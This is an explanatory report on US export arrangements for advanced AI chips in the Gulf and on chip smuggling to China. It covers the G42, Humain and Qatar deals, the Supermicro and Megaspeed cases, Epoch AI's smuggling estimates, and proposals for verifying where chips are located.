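President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such project outside the United States, with G42 leading a group of American partners. The two governments also agreed on a framework called the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership".

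Press reports at the time described a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. The agreement was not an export licence.

The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after OpenAI's American data-centre venture. It is a $30 billion project, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, and G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Builders started work in 2025 and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

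### The first licences

On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington that week. Humain, backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, was then six months old. Microsoft had obtained its own licence for chips in the UAE two weeks earlier, according to Qazinform's *U.S. approves AI chip exports to Saudi and UAE tech firms*.

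Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) valued the two approvals at about $1 billion, which is probably too low. For 70,000 chips, that is about $14,000 each, while the much weaker H100 cost $44,000 at release. Qazinform gives the same $1 billion for 35,000 chips, or about $29,000 each, which would still be cheap.

In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman called the approvals modest and estimated that a gigawatt of computing equals roughly 500,000 chips. OpenAI's Texas site has about the same ratio, which supports the estimate. Nvidia's rack of 72 GB300s draws up to about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts a chip. Cooling and other losses might add 10 to 25 per cent, which gives between 410,000 and 470,000 chips per gigawatt. The Gulf's heat increases the need for cooling, so the true number there is probably a little below Soliman's.

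At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, a licence for 35,000 chips is enough to fill 70 megawatts of data-centre capacity. That is about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts and 1.4 per cent of the five-gigawatt campus. Humain plans a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The centre would need about 250,000 chips, seven times what Humain's licence allows.

The licences still allowed each company 2.7 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country through ordinary licences. The rule's cap for such a country was equivalent to about 13,000 GB300s over three years.

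### The first deliveries

Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many. The shipment came almost a year after the framework and nearly six months after G42's licence. There seems to have been no similar public confirmation of a delivery to Humain.

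Al Otaiba also said that the campus's first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In September, Reuters still described them as due before the end of the year. Chips can arrive well before the power and cooling needed to run them, so the delivery alone does not show how much computing the UAE has gained.

### Licence-free access until April 2027

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave the UAE better terms than any other Gulf state has. It removed the country from two lists of destinations that raise concerns, one about missiles and the other about chemical and biological weapons, and moved it to Country Group A:5, a list of close partners. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), attributes the change partly to the UAE's help against Iran during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026.

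The new status covers many goods besides chips, including military items, satellites and equipment for oil production. For chips, BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE as a whole and exempted particular buyers:

- All UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42.
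- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

These buyers can import any number of the best AI chips without a licence. Every end user of a shipment has to be on the list, so G42 cannot pass its chips to an Emirati company that lacks approval. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, still needs licences, but BIS intends to look favourably on its applications. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* points out that the exemption for G42 and Core42 covers only chips, not the military and dual-use goods.

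The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS expects both to have become American companies by then. If they have not, they must apply to keep their status, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

BIS did not define what becoming an American company involves. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could involve moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent company or changing the shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. That seems right, because a company controlled by the UAE's security adviser would be an odd candidate for American ownership. An American office alone would presumably not be enough, since BIS usually looks at the ultimate parent.

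If G42 lost its exemption, it would depend on licences again. Government ministries could still import chips, but they could not have G42 run them, because the rule excludes contractors. G42's American partners at Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle, would keep their access, so the campus could continue with American companies owning more of the chips.

Saudi Arabia received none of this. Humain has a licence, which BIS can revoke for a particular product or user. Park attributes the difference partly to defence ties, because the UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, a status it shares only with India. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Links to China explain the difference less well, because both countries have them. Huawei has run cloud services from Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Abu Dhabi's state funds Mubadala and ADIA still invest in China.

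### How the November rule fits in

The remote access rule of November 2026 keeps these terms in place, although it contains a new licence requirement for chips going to the UAE.

In July, BIS rewrote its regulations only for the lower band of controlled chips. For top-level chips such as the GB300, the licence requirement still came from the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which BIS enforced against some countries and not others. G42's exemption for those chips was a statement that BIS would not enforce the requirement against it. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November, which ended the worldwide requirement. The older country-based rules no longer covered the UAE, because BIS had moved it to the favoured group.

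Any private company in the UAE could therefore have bought top-level chips without a licence if BIS had not added a licence requirement for the UAE to the regulations. The requirement includes the exception for preapproved entities that Holland & Knight describe.

G42 still faces limits on serving Chinese customers despite its preapproval. BIS noted in July that preapproval leaves the controls on particular end uses and end users in place. These controls include the November limit on computing for Chinese companies, which applies to data centres anywhere in the world, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. A G42 data centre that supplied more than this to Chinese companies would need a licence for its chips.

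### Qatar and Israel

Qatar was promised the largest officially announced number of chips. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The department promised future authorisations, and the chips have yet to arrive.

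Qatar's ceiling may allow more computing than it seems to, because the department announced it as a number of chips. The 2025 approvals were for the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, so a buyer of stronger chips would get fewer of them. If Qatar's licences follow the announcement's wording, Qatar gains by waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, and installing 300,000 of those. The Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by setting its caps in total processing performance (TPP). Its highest ceiling for a single middle-tier company in one country equals about 83,000 GB300s, which is less than QAI's share alone.

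A week later Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israel by 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Israel appears not to need a government agreement like Qatar's, because it is in one of two country groups that BIS exempts from the licence requirement covering the Gulf.

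The table uses 500,000 chips per gigawatt. Rubin chips draw more power than Blackwells, so the Qatari and Israeli figures would be higher if buyers chose them.

| Date | Buyer or place | Number of chips | Kind of commitment | Power needed (gigawatts) | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE | up to 500,000 a year | preliminary agreement, from press reports | 1 more each year | first batch in May 2026, size unpublished |
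| November 2025 | G42 | up to 35,000 | licence | 0.07 | may be part of that batch |
| November 2025 | Humain | up to 35,000 | licence | 0.07 | none confirmed |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42, eight American companies | no limit | exemption from licences | depends on purchases | unpublished |
| November 2026 | QAI | up to 100,000 | promise to authorise | 0.2 | none yet |
| November 2026 | American operators in Qatar | up to 200,000 | promise to authorise | 0.4 | none yet |
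| November 2026 | Israel | over 200,000 by 2030 | company plan | 0.4 | depends on partners |

The UAE rows describe successive arrangements for the same campus, so adding up the column would count some chips twice. The two 2025 licences together cover 0.14 gigawatts of chips. Even if all those chips have arrived, they would use less than 3 per cent of the campus's five gigawatts.

### What the buyers promised in return

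American officials attached conditions to all the government deals but have published few details, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the conditions are. The department said the 2025 licences depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The UAE also had to set up what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a secure system for handling American technology under joint oversight, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). For Qatar, the department named physical security, control of remote access and know-your-customer checks.

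BIS was more open on this point under the Diffusion Rule, when it published the security standard that validated companies had to meet. In his Middle East Institute memo, Soliman asked the department to publish the new requirements, because chipmakers and data-centre companies need to know the rules before they invest. He also wanted a set time between approval and delivery, because chips lose value while buyers wait.

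The condition on Chinese technology is partly public. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and G42's break with Huawei is consistent with that report. The promise does not seem to cover the whole economy, since Abu Dhabi's funds still invest in China. Huawei's cloud business in Saudi Arabia limits what any promise by Humain can achieve.

The investment conditions are the most visible. When the licences were approved, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) linked the partnership to Emirati money for American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals. The UAE has promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, or about a quarter of its economic output each year. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion in the week Humain got its licence. The White House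 valued its May 2025 economic partnership with Qatar at $1.2 trillion or more, over five times Qatar's annual economic output. Totals this large probably include a good deal of business that would have happened anyway.

In May 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, for a total of 80 megawatts, compared with the 200 due to open first in Abu Dhabi. The UAE has also agreed to invest in OpenAI's Stargate sites in the US. Whether it is keeping its promise depends on how much of a shared project counts as Emirati, which is unclear.

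The Commerce Department has published the American share only for Qatar, where American companies will operate two-thirds of the chips. The reported figure for the UAE was about four-fifths, but the July rule contains no such ratio. Until April 2027, G42 could legally import more chips than all the American companies there. The ratio matters a great deal for enforcement because American operators answer directly to American courts and regulators. BIS may have written the UAE ratio into an unpublished agreement.

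### Missiles and data centres

Iran struck Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, disproving the deals' assumption that a data centre in the Gulf would be safe. The strikes were part of a wave of missile and drone attacks on neighbours that host American forces, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahraini site because it supplied intelligence to the American military, according to EnterpriseAM.

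Amazon divides its cloud in each region into several zones with separate data centres, and customers can pay to keep copies of their data in more than one. In September the company said it could not restore access to data and other resources that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. Customers with copies elsewhere could carry on, but Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted that month.

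In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed.

Six people told Reuters that the Emirati authorities were revising the plans for the campus because of the threat, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. The protections under discussion include underground halls, air defences, blast-resistant concrete and space inside mountains for the most sensitive military work (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Reuters could not find out whether officials had approved a new plan or what it would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. The ambassador had already promised in May to "harden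 what needs hardening" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*).

Smaller sites would suit answering users' questions better than training very large models, which works best when tens of thousands of chips sit close together because the chips exchange data constantly. The UAE mainly advertises the campus as a way to serve customers across the region, so it could disperse the chips and still do that. It would lose some economies of scale, though, and American inspectors would have more sites to check.

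If some of the halls hold military systems, Iran will have a stronger reason to attack them. The July rule already lets the UAE's armed forces import AI chips without a licence, and their exemption, unlike G42's, has no end date.

State-owned computing is harder to back up than a large cloud company's. Amazon can move a customer's work to another country, but Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM that a government running banking or public services in its own data centre may have nowhere to move them. One solution is a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad that stays under the law of the country that owns it. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in Luxembourg on these terms since 2019. No Gulf state has one yet, and Marks thinks host countries will hesitate to accept data they cannot see.

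The war has not stopped construction. EnterpriseAM cites industry data showing that the Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity, with another 2.2 under construction and 12 in planning. Soliman pointed to Ukraine, which has kept building under Russian attack, but Ukraine has little choice about where to build. OpenAI and Microsoft can put their next data centre in Texas or Finland, so the more relevant test is whether they and their insurers keep choosing the Gulf.

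### The dispute over diversion and influence

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, has warned that chips sold to the UAE and Saudi Arabia could reach China.

The deals guard better against resale of the hardware than against remote use by Chinese companies. A licence for 35,000 GB300s covers about 490 racks, each weighing more than a tonne, which an inspector can count by visiting a few known buildings. The UAE's busy ports make it easier to divert chips before they reach a data centre, but buyers without approval still need licences. In justifying the July rule, BIS also cited its officer in the country and its work with Emirati authorities against illegal procurement. Remote use is harder to see from outside. Controlling it depends on how well G42 and Humain check their customers, and the standard for those checks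 is among the conditions the department has not published.

There is too little evidence yet to settle the argument, since the first chips under the new arrangements arrived only in May 2026. Warren's concern about the companies' history with China is reasonable. G42's supporters can answer that the company had far more to gain from American chips than from Chinese customers, and that losing its exemption would eliminate most of its planned growth.

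Other Democrats object to how the deals came about. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million transaction, and Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. The purchase is a reason to ask how hard American officials pressed for security conditions, though it does not show that any chip is at risk of reaching China. Nobody outside the governments and companies can check how hard they pressed while the conditions stay private.

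Soliman told EnterpriseAM before the midterm elections that even a Democratic House would not reverse the cooperation, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other too much. The Democrats, who had promised to investigate the deals if they won, have since won both chambers and take control in January 2027. G42's exemption expires three months later, so the Commerce Department may have to decide whether to renew it while Congress is asking for the documents behind it.

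## How restricted chips reach China through third countries

The largest smuggling cases made public so far run through Southeast Asia, not the Gulf. Locally owned companies there did not need an American licence to buy the chips until November 2026, so a smuggler needed only a local buyer whose claims the seller would believe.

### The usual route

In most of the cases, a company outside China orders servers from a manufacturer or distributor and says it will use them itself. That sale looks lawful. Someone then ships the servers onward under a false description, and a dealer in China sells them to the final customer. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and selling them is not a crime inside China.

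American and Asian authorities therefore have to detect the servers, or false statements about them, before the servers reach China. Trade records are of limited help. The non-profit C4ADS found only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along the region's smuggling routes in transactions from 2022 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Prosecutors have since alleged a single scheme nearly 200 times that size.

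### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three people with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China without licences. The indictment refers to the supplier only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Reuters reported that it is widely believed to be Supermicro. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025, and brokers sent them on in unmarked boxes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

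Prosecutors believe most of the servers ended up in China, but they give a value for only some of them, at least $510 million worth sent between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 a chip. At that price, about 16,000 chips went to China in about three weeks.

Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors described as a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and has since left its board, has not pleaded guilty. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former manager in its Taiwan office, is a fugitive. The charges against Liaw and Chang are unproven. Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior managers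 had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

### Prosecutions in Singapore and seizures in Malaysia

Singapore's main case concerns 917 servers that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bought from a local firm, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. In November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at the two buyers. They allege the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia. The case now covers five people and six companies, and Shi's next hearing is on 4 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

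In July, Singapore prosecutors charged Aperia and three other firms over false claims allegedly made when buying servers. The charges give Singapore a practical way to act without enforcing American law. Prosecutors do not have to show that the servers reached China, and so far they have not done so. Shi faces up to ten years in prison on each charge, and the authorities have frozen the sale of a property worth about S$55 million.

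In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 outbound servers with advanced AI chips in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. On 15 October they seized another 30, worth about $12.2 million and declared as electrical components. Associated Press (2026) reported that officials blamed one syndicate for five attempted smuggling operations, including both of these, and believed it was using Malaysia as a stop on the way to another Asian country, which they did not name.

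The October servers were worth about $407,000 each. If the servers in both shipments held the usual eight chips each, the officers stopped about 800 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. The two seizures show that the airport checks can work, but they barely reduce a flow of that size.

### A rack in Shanghai

Investigators and journalists have also worked backwards from servers already in China. In November 2026 Bloomberg News found loan documents showing that a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips as collateral for a 96-million-yuan loan. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. They can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China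 site tied to Alice Huang*, which carries Bloomberg's account.

Gigabyte Technology, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced its serial number to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025. According to The Rakyat Post, Gigabyte said it had obtained the necessary export permits and had the buyer agree in writing not to resell to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer for an explanation. Gigabyte could answer within days because it knew the serial number, which it learned only because the Chinese borrower needed a loan.

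A leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency lent 90 million yuan to another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, whose documents described a server with Blackwell chips. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, labelled "storage chassis" in its customs papers. The 40 or so units cost about $264,000 each, far too much for storage chassis but, Bloomberg found, a normal price for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips. Malaysia did not introduce its export permit until that July, so the false description may have been the only offence there.

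### Megaspeed

The Shanghai site also has ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to Jensen Huang. She founded the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming firm, 7Road. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites had counted servers and racks holding about 86,000, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. The case centers on the other 50,000 or so, some of which may have been in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia had not visited. Jensen Huang said in November 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. If so, Nvidia could settle much of the dispute by publishing the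 count.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China and says it obeys American export controls. On 12 November it announced that it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips, but it has not said how many it owns. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the Blackwell hardware to Shanghai, although Shanghai Shuoyao has described itself as one of Megaspeed's service providers. Company documents obtained by Reuters record $13.3 billion in deals between Megaspeed and customers including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* says the documents do not show any hardware going to China. At least some of the deals were for renting computing power abroad, which was generally legal at the time.

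The American investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list a month later, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

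The listing bars new sales to Megaspeed without a licence, which BIS will presume it should refuse, but it cannot bring back chips that Megaspeed no longer has. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to cover foreign-made goods such as Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a licence is now illegal, wherever the chip is made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS appears to be right about advanced chips, because its separate foreign direct product rule for them already applies worldwide, but the omission could matter for weaker ones.

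### The resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with Alice Huang. Their relationship bears on export policy because she was running one of Nvidia's biggest customers while US officials were investigating that company. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. They have not concluded that she engaged in espionage, according to Business Today's *'Correct and proper decision'*, and the Chinese government calls the accusation groundless. Jensen Huang has said he did not believe she was a spy and did not knowingly give her confidential information.

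On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back as CEO. Six days later it reinstated him, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had argued for his return. Trump told CNBC that the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence operation targeted Huang.

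Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, complained publicly that the Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and asked whether Nvidia had known its client. The department listed the company on the day Jensen Huang returned. Until then it had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Few people outside Washington had noticed the delay before this case. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of it.

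Jensen Huang testified to two House committees on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied.

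Huang could not tell the House how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company, according to the committee summary quoted in *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (Ozimek, 2026). The transcript contains the phrase "I do not recall" 138 times. This suggests that a chipmaker's assurances about its customers are no substitute for checks by officials, though it does not prove that Huang knew of any smuggling.

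### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Officials discover only some of the smuggling, so researchers have to estimate the rest. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It covers chips that physically entered China through the end of 2025, but not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Epoch AI's researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation. They set a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity, such as the share of smuggling that is discovered. A computer then drew a random value from each range, calculated a total and repeated this many times. Epoch AI reports the middle value of these totals and the range that contains 90 per cent of them.

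Epoch AI made two estimates, one of chips diverted from the legal supply chain and one of chips sold in China, because a smuggled chip normally goes through both steps. The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents, were diverted or went missing. The researchers lower this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raise it to account for unreported smuggling.

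A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation starts with 282,000 H100e, of which Supermicro accounts for 141,000, Megaspeed for 111,000 and all other cases for 30,000. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers as diverted, and the midpoint, three-quarters, is about 106,000. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero, so the simplified version counts half the missing chips, or about 55,000. Adding the smaller cases brings the total to 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80 per cent of what the reports allege is accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000.

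Dividing by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, gives an estimate of the whole:

| Assumed detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after the discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25 per cent | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 50 per cent | 560,000 | 310,000 |
| 80 per cent | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's middle assumption for the detection rate is about 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80. Its own diversion estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The last column of the table covers almost the same range, although only the detection rate varies. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 per cent, and corporate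 fraud, which it puts at 33.

### Counting the dealers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, though many handled only a few dozen chips a month. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips that year.

The typical values in those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,570 chips per dealer, or roughly 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 144,000 chips for 2024. The full simulation lets dealers differ in size, so a few very large ones can push the total much higher.

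For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 dealers because there was less reporting. It also allowed for much bigger sellers between April and July, when the US government had blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in that period. The middle estimate for the resale route over both years is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

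Epoch AI then combined the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion results because indictments contain specific quantities. The resulting estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time and a third of the computing power in China.

### Is 660,000 too high?

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost nine-tenths of the known allegations, which weakens the diversion estimate. A detection rate of 25 per cent implies three undiscovered chips for every one found. That is plausible for dealers who sell a few hundred chips at a time, but schemes worth billions of dollars are probably easier to notice. If investigators had found 60 per cent of the volume moved by large schemes and 25 per cent of the rest, the discounted allegations would imply only about 310,000 H100e.

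However, the alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors did not reveal it until March 2026. Other large schemes may be under way or under secret investigation. The estimate also depends heavily on how much of the allegations in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases one believes. If we count only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors specifically trace to China, and nothing for Megaspeed, the known cases total about 59,000 H100e.

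Two earlier estimates are lower. Researchers at CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk adopted that figure and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Both years, with 90 per cent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
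| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The first two rows are based on nearly the same number of chips for 2024. ChinaTalk treated every chip as an H100, while Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS estimate assumed that about a third were older A100s, each counted as about a third of an H100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk did, and more of them from the Blackwell generation.

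The three ranges overlap a good deal, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS work, and Epoch AI borrowed its method of counting dealers, so their agreement is weak evidence that the shared assumptions are right. A reasonable reading is that smugglers supplied several hundred thousand H100e by the end of 2025, and a total above a million is possible but would require many large schemes that are still unknown.

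Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026. American officials broke up several smuggling networks, and licensed sales of the H200 should have reduced demand for smuggled chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped those sales. Demand may therefore be rising again.

### What inspections can catch

BIS can send officers to check that a buyer still has its chips. In the Supermicro case, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in December 2025 to deceive an inspecting officer, to whom Sun allegedly made false statements. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China. Because dummy servers can pass a count, inspectors need to test the machines too, preferably without giving notice.

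Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained" and says this makes enforcement almost impossible. BIS officers have to follow servers through several countries, and foreign governments decide how much help to give. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can expose a particular network, but only if authorities already suspect the shipment.

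More staff would help with inspections, but understaffing is not the only problem. BIS had a file on Megaspeed for two years before adding the company to the Entity List, a step that takes few people. Bessent blamed the delay on the Commerce Department, which he said "had the pen". Senior officials disagreed about whether to list the company, and a larger budget would not have settled that.

### Checking where a chip is

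*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends using a chip's response time to verify its location. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could get such a reply from Johor but not from Shanghai, nearly 4,000 kilometres away. The chip must also prove its identity cryptographically, otherwise another machine nearby could reply for it.

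A fast reply confirms that a chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy, and a smuggled chip may not reply at all. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in September 2026, therefore treats such checks as a source of leads for inspectors. It concludes that a central system of this kind, backed by physical inspections, is feasible at a "non-trivial" cost but has significant shortcomings. It recommends that one organisation keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and that a trusted third party run the servers so that chipmakers are not checking themselves.

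Nvidia already has a version of the technology, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install software that reports their chips' location and other data but cannot switch the chips off. It was voluntary at first, which made it nearly useless against smugglers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install it, and that it would inspect sites after delivery. The system covers just over 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Megaspeed alone imported more than that. Nvidia has not published a timetable or said what will happen to customers who refuse.

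### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

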